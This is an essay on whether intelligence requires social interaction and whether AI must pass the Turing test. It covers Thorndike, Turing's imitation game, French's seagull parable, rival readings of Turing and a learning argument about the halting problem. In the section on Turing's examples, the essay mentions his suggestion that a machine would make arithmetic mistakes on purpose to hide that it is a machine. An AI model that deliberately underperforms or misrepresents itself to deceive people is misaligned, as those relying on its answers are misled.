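# Does intelligence require social interaction, and must an artificial intelligence pass the Turing test?

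## The question and the four claims inside it

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a thing must interact with other minds to be intelligent. The disagreement matters to artificial intelligence (AI) because one of the field's oldest tests is a conversation. In the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Some people treat passing as the criterion of real machine intelligence. Others think that a machine could reason, plan and do a great deal of harm without being able to hold a conversation.

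Two old programs illustrate the disagreement. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum presented ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence a user typed for keywords and repeated the user's own words back. Some users believed they were writing to a real person, although ELIZA had almost no information about the world and could not make even simple inferences. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, could plan many moves ahead but could not hold a conversation. It beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a result that *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013) counts among the milestones of the field.

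Someone who thinks intelligence is fundamentally about solving problems will say that Deep Blue better deserves the name "artificial intelligence" than Weizenbaum's ELIZA. Someone who thinks it is fundamentally about understanding others may well deny the name to both, while granting that Weizenbaum at least pursued the right goal.

### Interaction, competence and general intelligence

Social interaction is an exchange in which each party's behaviour responds to the other's. Two people haggling over a rug interact, but a man reading a dead author's letters does not interact with the author, because nothing he does changes the letters. Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024), in *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, similarly describe patterns that the parties regulate jointly. Froese and Zapata-Fonseca (2017), in *Alignment in social interactions*, object to a related definition, "reciprocal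 exchange of information", because "information" is ambiguous. "Responds" is ambiguous too, since two thermostats in one room respond to each other. Requiring both parties to be agents, meaning things that pursue goals, excludes the thermostats on most views of what a goal is.

Social competence is the ability to understand, predict and influence other agents, including through conversation. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide something close to it into reading social cues such as tone of voice, "theory of mind" (the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend), and social skills, including negotiation, deception and persuasion. Having this ability is different from interacting, and either can occur without the other. A castaway keeps his social competence but has no one to interact with. Agents can also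 interact without understanding one another. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to computer simulations in which very simple agents of this kind, each running through a fixed sequence of operations, together produce recognisably social phenomena.

General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environment, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that has this ability at about the human level or above, but definitions differ on what the human level must include. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores machines out of 100, across ten domains, on whether they match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Theory of mind accounts for 2 of the 100 points. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scored 57. It earned both points for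 theory of mind and none of the ten points for storing new long-term memories, so its shortfall on this scale had little to do with understanding other minds.

Burnell and colleagues give social ability a much larger place. Social cognition is one of their ten faculties, and they hold that a machine that lags behind people in any of the ten cannot match the generality of human intelligence. The two schemes are closer than this difference suggests, because Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100 as AGI, so a machine that lost only the two points for theory of mind would still fall short. Both schemes take the human adult as their model, so it is unsurprising that they include dealing with other people. This doesn't settle whether a mind unlike ours would need that ability, and Burnell and colleagues themselves think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant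 to artificial systems.

### Thorndike's division

Long before there were computers to test, psychologists suspected that dealing with people is a separate ability. In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, an article for Harper's Monthly Magazine, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) denied that a person has one amount of one kind of intelligence and, for practical purposes, distinguished three kinds. Mechanical intelligence is the ability to understand and manage things, such as knives, lathes, rivers and storms. Social intelligence is the ability to understand and manage people, "to act wisely in human relations". Abstract intelligence is the ability to understand and manage ideas and symbols, such as words, numbers and legal decisions.

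Thorndike thought that people are fairly consistent within each kind of intelligence and much less so between kinds. A man who learns carpentry quickly would often have made a good plumber, but the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman because he lacks social intelligence. Thorndike accepted that the abilities are roughly correlated, so someone very good at one thing tends to be above average at others. His evidence for the gaps is partly anecdotal. He mentions a man who was confined to an asylum as feeble-minded but played first-rate chess. The tests he could print were of abstract intelligence.

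He explained why he had no good test of social intelligence. One could show a child photographs of faces and ask which lady is worried, but he doubted that pictures could replace real people. Social intelligence, he wrote, needs human beings to respond to. If he is right, displaying one of the three intelligences requires interaction, but it does not follow that the other two need it. Deep Blue would have a very narrow slice of abstract intelligence even though it does not converse.

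### Four claims

People who say that intelligence requires social interaction may mean any of four things.

The boldest claim, the constitutive one, is that social interaction is part of what it is to think or be intelligent, roughly as having an opponent is part of playing a tennis match. A single possible thinker that takes part in no social interaction would refute it, because the claim is about what intelligence is, not how it usually comes about. The closest views in the research literature are those of the "interactionists", who oppose explaining social life entirely by what happens inside individual heads. *Toward an integrative account of social cognition* quotes the interactionist Gallagher's slogan: "What we call social cognition is first of all social interaction."

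In *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) had pairs of volunteers move along an invisible line in a virtual space, where each could bump into three objects that felt identical. Two of the objects moved as the partner moved, but only one of them, the partner's avatar, let the partner feel the contact and react. The researchers concluded that interaction can be constitutive of detecting another agent and of experiencing that agent's presence. This claim is narrow. The task was to find another person, so we would expect that person's reactions to play a part. The experiment gives no evidence about whether working out a proof or a route home also requires another person.

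The developmental claim is that an individual needs social interaction to become intelligent. An individual who became intelligent without ever having had company would refute it. This claim and the constitutive one often appear together. For example, *A Radical Reassessment of the Body in Social Cognition* treats enculturation as the major driving force of human development and also holds that people constitute meaning jointly in their interactions, rather than separately in their own heads. One could accept the first thesis and reject the second, just as one can think that people need water to learn to swim without thinking that water is part of knowing how to swim.

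The evolutionary claim is that intelligence evolved mainly because of the demands of social life. It would be refuted if intelligence across many lineages turned out to correlate with something else instead, such as the difficulty of finding food. Mathur and colleagues report a version of it for our own species as a hypothesis. Even if it is true, we can infer little from it about what any individual needs today, because a trait's current use can differ from the reason it evolved. Feathers, for example, probably evolved for warmth or display before any animal flew with them.

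The last claim is evidential, that social interaction is how we find out whether something is intelligent. A reliable way of recognising intelligence without any exchange would refute it. Thorndike attributes the claim to an imaginary Mr Jones, who needs only a fifteen-minute interview to measure a man's intelligence. Someone objects that a man may be slow and incorrect in answering questions but quick to find the trouble with a car. Research on animals raises a similar difficulty. Halmes notes that experimenters cannot give an animal instructions in language, so they let it work for rewards, mostly food, and infer its abilities from its performance. Hardly anybody would deny that interaction is one good way among several to detect intelligence, but these examples already cast doubt on the stronger claim that it is the only way.

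A short example shows how one of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose that engineers teach a program mathematics over several years by answering its questions and correcting its mistakes, and that no program of this design learns without such tutoring. They then seal it in a vault, where it proves new theorems and prints the proofs with nobody there to read them. The developmental claim is true of this program. If the program is thinking in the vault, the constitutive claim is false. The evidential claim is false too, at least in its strict form, since somebody could open the vault later and check the proofs without talking to the program. A defender of the constitutive claim might reply that the earlier tutoring is part of the program's present thinking. Perhaps it is, but the constitutive claim is then weakened to one very close to the developmental claim.

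### Four ways of being non-social

"Non-social" is ambiguous too, and a system can be non-social in one way while being perfectly sociable in another.

An artificial intelligence may never have learned from others. For example, a program can master a board game from the rules alone by playing only against itself. By contrast, engineers train chatbots on enormous quantities of text that people wrote.

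An artificial intelligence may have no model of other minds. This is less of a handicap than it sounds, at least in simple settings. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* notes that an arrow works as well as a cue as another agent's gaze, which researchers once thought required social cognition to interpret. The paper also cites evidence that too much social cognition can spoil a negotiation. How far this holds beyond simple settings is an open question. In the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the editors ask whether machines could have the benefits of theory of mind without the human cognition and social life in which it arose.

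Another condition is being unable to converse. Deep Blue could not converse, and a hospital patient with a tube in his throat and both hands in plaster temporarily cannot, though he may understand everyone at the bedside. A good command of language also does not guarantee the rest of social competence. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on separate five-level scales for language and social interaction. In November 2024 it rated AI at level 3 for language and level 2 for social interaction. Newer machines have since replaced the ones it rated, but the reason for keeping separate scales still applies.

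Finally, a system may be able to converse but unwilling to. Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it will tend to do). A suspect who stays silent under questioning is able to speak, but to the questioner his silence looks the same as that of someone who has lost the power of speech. This is a problem for any test that consists of questions.

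Used without qualification, "non-social system" means a system that lacks social competence towards people. The silent suspect and the patient have this competence, so the term excludes them. The self-taught game program is a non-social system because it cannot understand, predict or influence anybody, not because it taught itself.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Philosophers call a condition necessary for something if the thing cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the thing. Oxygen is necessary for a log fire but not sufficient, because a woodpile can sit in the open air without burning. Heavy rain is sufficient to wet an uncovered street. It is not necessary, because a burst water main could also wet the street.

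"Is the Turing test a good test of intelligence?" is therefore two questions. If passing is sufficient, everything that passes is intelligent, and a critic can refute this by producing something unintelligent that passes. ELIZA points in that direction, although fooling some users is a long way from passing a careful test. If passing is necessary, everything that fails is unintelligent, and the counterexample would be something intelligent that fails. Deep Blue is at least a first attempt at one. Halmes makes a complaint of each sort, that a good performance in the test does not imply higher intelligence and that the test is too anthropocentric to serve for every kind of mind. These complaints are independent, since showing that an unintelligent program can chat convincingly leaves open whether a real intelligence could be unable to. Anyone who holds that an AI must pass the Turing test is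 claiming that passing is necessary, and unintelligent chatbots that pass do not refute that claim.

### Two senses of "AI"

The word "AI" adds another difficulty because it names both a kind of technology and an achievement. In the first sense, it covers programs that search, plan, classify or learn, however modest the result, so a chess program and ELIZA both count. In the second sense, a machine is AI only if it is really intelligent, and many people would deny that a chess program that can do nothing else meets this standard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an argument of this type from the AI researcher François Chollet, who held in 2019 that benchmark scores measure skill rather than intelligence, since enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason.

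So a person who says "that isn't AI, it can't even talk" and a person who answers "of course it is, look at how it works" may agree about the machine but use "AI" in different senses. In the technological sense, the claim that AI must pass the Turing test is false, because Deep Blue counts as AI and could not hold a conversation. The claim is worth arguing about only when "AI" means an achievement, and the standard for that achievement tends to move. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as specialised systems master tasks once thought to require human intelligence.

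"AGI" has always named an achievement, but its definitions differ. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) illustrates why the choice of definition matters. If AGI means parity with a well-educated adult across the full range of cognitive abilities, a machine with an uneven profile does not qualify, however strong its best results are. The earliest definitions already differed on whether social competence is required. As Burnell and colleagues recount, Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and are usable in essentially any phase of operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve a variety of complex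 problems and learn to solve new ones. A machine with no social competence could arguably satisfy that definition but hardly Gubrud's, since the work for which we need human intelligence includes bargaining with people and giving them orders.

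## Turing's imitation game and the systems it leaves out

People who require an AI to pass the Turing test usually cite Turing as their authority, so his exact proposal matters. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing rejected the approach of defining "machine" and "think", because definitions based on ordinary usage would make the answer depend on something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He instead replaced the question with a guessing game.

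### The rules

Turing first describes the game with only human players. A man and a woman sit in one room, and a judge of either sex sits in another. The judge knows the two players only as X and Y, questions both, and must say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge. If the judge asks about the length of his hair, he may reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that the judge should ignore the other player, but this doesn't help because the man can write the same thing. The players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter (a typewriter that sends text along a wire), so that their voices don't give anything away.

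Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asks whether the judge will now decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. This comparison is the closest his rules come to a pass mark. If judges correctly pick out the man in 60 games out of 100, a machine does as well as he does if they pick it out in 60 or fewer. It isn't entirely clear who should then play the woman's part. Turing gives it to a man when he restates the question later in the paper, and Wheeler (2020) notes in *Deceptive Appearances* that commentators still dispute whether the sex of the human player matters. The version most people know leaves out the game between a man and a woman, and the judge just tries to tell a machine from a person.

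Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Judges would therefore be wrong in at least three games out of ten, compared with five out of ten if they guessed at random. He expected the computers to need a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, roughly six thousand times that of the machine then working at Manchester.

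The figure of three games out of ten comes from Turing's prediction about the end of the century, though some people treat it as the pass mark of the Turing test. A machine could fulfil the prediction without meeting the standard in the rules. If judges pick out the man in 60 games out of 100 and the machine in 70, the prediction has come true, but the machine falls short of the standard because it deceived the judges less often than the man did.

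### Why conversation

Turing wanted to draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh would not make it better at thinking, so the judge may not see, touch or hear the players. He wrote that we should not penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may brag about their strength or heroism, but the judge cannot demand a demonstration.

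Questions and answers can also introduce almost any field of human endeavour, and Turing gives a few examples. A player asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge declines, saying that he never could write poetry. Given a chess position, he finds the mating move after fifteen seconds. He also takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing may well have intended the error, since he later says that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose so that its accuracy did not reveal that it was a machine.

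Another advantage of the imitation game is that the judge can ask follow-up questions. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. In reply, Turing pointed to the oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking a machine questions about its sonnet that a recording of somebody reading the poem could not answer. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the line comparing someone to one, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner mentions Christmas, the machine objects that "a winter's day" means a typical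 winter's day, not a special one.

Turing thought that if Jefferson still was not satisfied, he would have to say that the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and that the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. We normally avoid this conclusion by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". All of this concerns how a judge could find out about a mind, so it supports a moderate form of the evidential claim. It does not support the constitutive claim, because an examiner's questions can reveal that a pupil understands geometry without being part of his understanding.

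The text channel excludes the body from the test, but the machine still needs a good deal of social competence. To mislead a judge, it must work out how the judge expects a person to answer, including when a person would be slow or wrong, and answer that way. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to give the answers a man would naturally give. A system without any grasp of people cannot identify those answers, so it will lose the game even if it plays chess and adds figures perfectly. It will lose partly because of its perfect addition, since the judge expects a person to make mistakes.

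### Turing's own objection

Turing saw that his game might be unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass as a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would conclude that he can't think. Likewise, a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one". He replied only that it need not trouble us if somebody builds a machine that plays the game satisfactorily.

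Turing's reply works only for machines that pass. If one machine passes and passing is good enough, we have a thinking machine, even if other thinking machines would fail. For the machines that fail, the objection remains as strong as he said it was. So passing is at most sufficient for thinking, and a gullible judge or a lucky program might produce a pass that means little. Turing could leave the objection there because he was replacing the question "Can machines think?", and one clear case of a thinking machine is enough to answer yes.

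If passing a test is sufficient but not necessary for thinking, failing it doesn't prove that something can't think, and Turing seems to have realised this. He remarks that if digital computers turned out to be unable to do well in the game, his criterion for thinking would be "unsatisfactory", but he does not say that this would prove that computers can't think.

When a non-social system fails the Turing test, the failure shows only that it cannot pass for a person. Deep Blue would fail because it cannot answer even a greeting, and so would a hospital patient who can neither speak nor type. We need another way to find out whether either of them can reason or plan.

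### The seagull test

Forty years later, the psychologist Robert French argued that the game is much narrower than Turing's objection suggests. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) accepts Turing's claim that anything that passes is intelligent, but rejects his claim that somebody would soon build a machine that passes. He thinks the reason machines will fail also makes the game "virtually useless as a real test for intelligence".

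He illustrates the point with a parable. On a large Nordic island, the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, staying up, because clouds and balloons do that, and having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. They give up on a definition and adopt a test. One radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks an inventor's machine. The philosophers may run any experiment, but they may watch only the screens. They will certify that the machine flies if they can never tell which screen shows the seagull. Otherwise they will pass no judgment, because "failing the Test proves nothing".

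French compares Turing's game to a test for flight that some philosophers base on the Nordic seagull. The test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps every seagull from another island, because it tests only for flying as a Nordic seagull does it. French argues that Turing's game likewise tests for intelligence "as practiced by a human being", so something extremely intelligent would fail if its answers were not thoroughly human. He adds that the game is all or nothing, although we ordinarily think that dogs are more intelligent than sparrows, and sparrows more intelligent than spiders.

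The seagull test is laughable because we already know that helicopters fly, but we have no equally uncontroversial example of an intelligence quite unlike ours. The analogy therefore won't persuade someone who thinks that intelligence just is the human kind. French would probably agree that this is a difficulty, since he concludes that philosophers of AI may need a theory of intelligence more than a test for it.

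French argues that a machine's answers would not be human enough by relying on what he calls subcognitive questions, whose answers reveal the unconscious network of associations that a person builds up over a lifetime. He lets the judge poll other people beforehand. He assumes that the judge, the people polled and the human player share a culture, and the machine must pretend to belong to it too. He also assumes that the machine has never fallen off a bicycle or tasted strawberries.

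One such task comes from psychology laboratories. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The judge measures these recognition times in a group of people the day before, sets both players the same task, and picks as human the one whose times are closer to the average. A critic may object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, or that a typed conversation should not reveal them, so French also offers questions that need only text. For example, the judge can ask the players to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal on a scale from 0 to 10. Most people will think it dreadful, because it calls up "ugly", "blob" and "bog", though "Flugly" is rather a nice name for a child's teddy bear. The machine cannot look up either word in a dictionary. The judge can also ask about ordinary words. French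 would rate dry leaves about 4 out of 10 as hiding places, but no definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them.

The judge cannot leave such questions out, because anything that tests a player's ability to categorize things or draw analogies will depend on associations of this kind. A game confined to questions like "What is the capital of France?" would not test much. The teleprinter also hides the body less well than Turing hoped. French imagines a being just like us except that its eyes are attached to its knees. Riding a bicycle, wearing long trousers and walking down a crowded corridor would all be different for it, so its associations would differ too. A patient judge could detect this from text alone, even though nobody thinks that intelligence depends on where one's eyes are.

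French returned to the argument in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), where he called the test too hard and too human-centred for any machine that is not a "physical, social and behavioural carbon copy of ourselves". In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2002) disputed French's prediction that machines would fail, challenging the idea that a machine must have lived a human life to answer French's questions. Turney's program counted how often words occur together in 350 million web pages and derived ratings from the counts. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reports that the program failed on quite simple questions because it could not take account of how the words in a question relate to each other.

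That dispute concerned a crude program. Language models learn from far more text and are a much more serious challenge to French's prediction. But the parable does not depend on the prediction. Even if an inventor built a mechanical gull that fooled both philosophers, helicopters would still fail their test despite being able to fly.

### What a pass would mean

Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about why success in the game should have anything to do with thinking. Their answers also affect what we should conclude about machines that fail.

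The most common reading of Turing is that he was a behaviourist, someone who holds that having a mind consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, traces this reading to Wolfe Mays, a colleague of Turing's at Manchester, and quotes a well-known later version by the philosopher Ned Block. Block defines intelligence as the disposition to produce "a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of verbal stimuli. Because this is a definition, it makes conversational ability both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. A more modest behaviourist would say only that it is sufficient.

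Some evidence supports the behaviourist reading. In a BBC radio debate in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman said that, if he had understood the test properly, one may not "go behind the scenes" and criticise the machine's method. Proudfoot says that Turing agreed, while Wheeler says more cautiously that Turing did not object. But Proudfoot thinks behaviourism cannot explain the game's design, because a behaviourist could just set the machine a series of tasks, whereas Turing hid the players, added a human being and counted the judge's mistakes. Her objection is good but perhaps not decisive. A judge who may ask about anything can conveniently set an open-ended series of tasks, and the human player shows what ordinary answers look like.

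James Moor, another philosopher, treated passing the test as evidence of thinking. As Proudfoot quotes him, a machine that passed a rigorous test would give us "good inductive grounds for attributing intelligence or thinking to it". On his view, thinking consists of inner processes, which we postulate in other people to explain what they do, and he saw no reason why we could not learn about a computer's thinking in the same way. If somebody opened a machine that had passed and found only an enormous table with a stored reply for every possible conversation, Block's behaviourist would still have to call the machine intelligent, whereas Moor could say that the evidence had misled us.

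Proudfoot denies that Turing held this view, citing Turing's remark in the same radio debate that once we see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. But one can hold Moor's view without attributing it to Turing, and it requires the least of anyone who wants to use the test.

Proudfoot's own reading begins with *Intelligent Machinery*, a report Turing wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory. Proudfoot quotes its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", where Turing wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on its properties. One man might consider an object intelligent while another, who had found out the rules of its behaviour, would not.

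Turing then described the first version of the imitation game, which used chess and involved no conversation. A rather poor chess player plays against an opponent in another room, who is either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person working through written rules as a computer would. The player may find it quite difficult to tell which. Turing said he had tried a less tidy form of this experiment.

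Proudfoot takes "emotional concept" to mean what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept. Colour is the usual example. On one view, a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light, and looking that way is part of what it is to be red. Proudfoot's corresponding criterion is that a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average judge in an unrestricted imitation game in the actual world. In an unrestricted game, the judge may raise almost any topic, unlike in the chess version, and an average judge is not an expert on machines. The restriction to the actual world excludes the enormous table of stored replies, which is logically possible but impossible to build. Proudfoot states only a sufficient condition because, like most careful readers, she takes Turing to allow that an intelligent machine might fail.

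Turing may not have meant that a machine's intelligence depends on how people respond to it. Peter Millican and Bernardo Gonçalves think that by "emotional" he was referring to prejudice against machines. Proudfoot (2022) replies in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* that Turing did call some objections to machine intelligence "purely emotional", but that he also called the idea of intelligence itself emotional rather than mathematical, which is a different use of the word. This seems right. Yet the 1948 remark is about what we regard as intelligent, and two people can regard a machine differently without its intelligence depending on either of them. Wheeler, who is sympathetic to Proudfoot here, reaches a response-dependent view by reading "regard" as "rightly regard".

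Shlomo Danziger gives society the role that Proudfoot gives to the judge. According to Proudfoot's 2022 paper, Danziger thinks Turing held that machines are intelligent if human society would see them as intelligent, and that there is nothing further to inquire into. Similarly, a banknote is money because people treat it as money. On this reading, success in the game would not make a machine intelligent, but it would eventually change people's attitude to machines. This fits Turing's prediction that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but it fits less well with his scorn for Gallup polls or his calling the game a "criterion". Proudfoot adds that Turing expected people to dismiss a machine's achievement as "really rather base" once they learned how the machine did it, so he can hardly have counted on such achievements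 to win them over.

Proudfoot and Danziger both bring other minds into the account of intelligence, but their claims are weaker than the constitutive claim. Even if we strengthened Proudfoot's criterion so that only things that would appear intelligent to a judge are intelligent, a machine would need only the capacity to make that impression, which it could have without ever meeting a judge. Similarly, a tomato in a dark cellar is still red because it would look red in the light. Danziger's view does require a society with an attitude to machines, but people can have attitudes to a machine that has never exchanged a word with anyone.

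### Wheeler's criticism of Proudfoot

Wheeler agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, but argues that Proudfoot has picked the wrong kind of response-dependence. On what he calls the transparency model, having a property is just producing the right response in the right observers. Redness may be like this. On the reference-fixing model, we use our responses only to pick out some examples, and anything that shares their underlying nature has the property too. We first identify water as the wet, colourless, tasteless stuff, and then discover that it is H₂O. Something can then be water without seeming to be. Wheeler borrows the example of a tiny sample of H₂O somewhere in Siberia that never produces the usual sensations in anybody. Conversely, fool's gold seems to be gold but isn't. For intelligence, the underlying nature would be a computational profile, a pattern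 of information processing that a brain and a machine might share.

In a 2013 paper, Proudfoot called it anachronistic to ask which kind of account Turing intended. Wheeler replies that she has in effect chosen the transparency model, because she denies that facts about a machine's inner computation are evidence of intelligence. On the reference-fixing model, such facts could be excellent evidence.

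Wheeler thinks the choice creates two difficulties. The first concerns experts, whom Turing excluded from judging because they can explain and predict what a machine does and therefore refuse to call it intelligent. Turing evidently thought them mistaken. On the transparency model, the expert is mistaken simply because she disagrees with the novice, which Wheeler finds implausible. On the reference-fixing model, she is mistaken about a real property of the machine, its computational nature. The second difficulty is that the account may be circular. We can explain what it is to be red by mentioning sensations, which are not themselves red, but a judge's verdict on a machine is itself an exercise of intelligence, so the account uses intelligence to explain intelligence. Wheeler claims only that Turing is better off without this problem, not that it is fatal.

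In 2022 Proudfoot saved her direct answer to Wheeler for a forthcoming paper, *Intelligence Naturalized, Turing-Style*, but she kept to the position Wheeler had attacked, that no property a machine has independently of our responses, including its computational structure, is enough for thinking. Her reply to other critics also bears on the problem of the expert. She argued that specifying normal judges and conditions is meant to screen out individual bias, and that judgments free of such bias can be objective in one respectable sense. She could then say that the expert is badly placed to judge a machine, as someone under a green lamp is badly placed to judge a colour. The expert could plausibly reply that knowing how a machine works is not much like standing under a green lamp.

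The circularity looks less serious because Proudfoot's criterion applies to computers and is not meant to explain what makes the human judge intelligent. We can also count a judge's wrong identifications without first knowing what intelligence is.

Wheeler's reading has its own difficulty. Wheeler quotes Turing saying in the 1952 debate that one might be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". If Turing accepted this definition, discovering that thinking is computational would lead us to stop calling it thinking, rather than show us what thinking had been all along.

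### A theorem-prover that cannot chat

Suppose engineers build a machine that proves theorems. When a mathematician enters a conjecture in formal notation, it often prints a proof that people have sought for decades, sometimes using concepts it devised for the purpose. It cannot process English and has no model of the people who read its proofs. In the imitation game, it responds to "good morning" with an error message, so the judge identifies it as the machine every time. Is this machine intelligent?

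Failing Turing's imitation game doesn't settle whether a machine is intelligent, because passing is at most sufficient for intelligence. Turing acknowledged a "very strong" objection to the test, that a machine might think in a very different way from a person, and this could be true of a machine that fails.

French reaches the same verdict on the test result, and would instead ask whether the machine can categorise, generalise, make analogies and learn. A machine that devises useful new concepts presumably does some of this, so it is at least a candidate for some degree of intelligence. But French believes that any intelligence needs a network of overlapping associations, even if it is nothing like ours, so he would also ask whether the theorem-prover has one.

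On Moor's reading, the failed conversation is evidence that the machine lacks whatever processes produce human conversation, while the proofs are evidence that it reasons. If reasoning best explains how the machine finds its proofs, we can provisionally conclude that it thinks, at least for this kind of thinking. We should withdraw that conclusion if someone opens the cabinet and finds that the proofs were stored there from the start.

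The theorem-prover doesn't meet Proudfoot's criterion, but the criterion is only a sufficient condition for intelligence, so again we can't tell whether the theorem-prover is intelligent. We could adapt the 1948 game by replacing the chess moves with conjectures and proofs, and ask a judge to tell the machine from a mathematician. The theorem-prover might do well, unless it was so good that the judge could tell it was a machine. But doing well in this game would not meet Proudfoot's criterion, which requires the unrestricted game.

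For Wheeler, whether the theorem-prover is intelligent depends on its internal computational profile. If it shares the profile of things that converse intelligently, it is intelligent even though it will never convince a judge, just as the Siberian water is still water. If its profile is fundamentally different, it is not intelligent, however good its proofs are. Since nobody has established what the profile is, we have to suspend judgment. This view could deny intelligence to a machine that thinks very differently from us, which was the case that worried Turing.

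On Danziger's reading, whether the theorem-prover is intelligent depends on how people regard such systems. It is not intelligent if society sees it as an elaborate calculator, but it may become intelligent if attitudes change, even though the machine stays the same. Two societies could disagree about identical copies of it and both be right.

A modest behaviourist can ignore the machine's failure at conversation and may count its proofs as intelligent behaviour. Only Block's formula rules out intelligence because the machine can't talk, since it defines intelligence as a disposition to give sensible verbal responses. Turing can't consistently have held that definition if he meant it when he called the objection to his own test strong. The objection is that a machine might think without being able to hold a conversation, which the definition makes impossible.

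## Language models that pass the Turing test

*Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (Edmonds and Gershenson, 2012) appeared before any program had passed a careful Turing test. Edmonds and Gershenson argued that no machine would ever pass one "out of the box", meaning with only the abilities its designers had deliberately given it. They thought a machine would first need a long upbringing in a human culture to pick up the habits and shared knowledge of the people it had to imitate.

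This developmental claim is about passing the test, not about intelligence as such. Edmonds and Gershenson agree with French that the test detects only human intelligence, and they mention that a person with influenza, or an alien whose language we don't know, might fail it despite being intelligent. They combine a mathematical argument about learning with a more ordinary one about culture.

### The limited halting problem

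The mathematics is supposed to show that learning can achieve something that design cannot. It concerns Turing machines, the mathematical model of a computer program that Turing published in 1936. Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. The halting problem is to decide whether any given program will stop on any given input. Turing proved that no program can decide this correctly in every case.

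Edmonds and Gershenson consider finite versions of the halting problem. Suppose we number all possible programs, choose a number n, and ask only about the first n programs and the first n inputs. The answers fit in a table with n rows and n columns, where an entry is 1 if that program halts on that input and 0 if it never does. For n = 3, the table has nine entries. Some program prints the correct table, because a program can print any nine digits typed into it, but the difficulty is finding out which nine digits to type.

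Their learner starts with a table of 0s. It runs every program on every input for one step and changes the entry to 1 wherever a program has halted. It then does the same for two steps, then three, and so on without end. (The published listing doesn't show the number of steps increasing, but the argument requires it.) Any program that halts does so after a finite number of steps, so its entry eventually becomes 1 and stays that way. The entries for programs that never halt are correct from the start. The table therefore never gets worse, and after some finite time it is entirely correct. But nobody can tell when that has happened, because a remaining 0 may belong to a program that never halts or to one that hasn't halted yet.

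Suppose a designer had a procedure that always halts and delivers, for every n, a program containing the correct table. To find out whether program 7 halts on input 12, we could ask for the table for n = 12 and look up the entry for program 7. We could do this for any program and any input, which would solve the general halting problem. That is impossible, so no such procedure exists, although the never-ending learner eventually gets each table right.

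An obvious objection is that the learner is itself a program, which any ordinary computer could run. Logicians already call this kind of process trial-and-error computation. Edmonds and Gershenson expect "formalists" to complain that they have compared a machine that must halt with one that need not. They reply that this difference is the central point, because computation in the textbook sense is the result of a finished process, whereas learning is ongoing.

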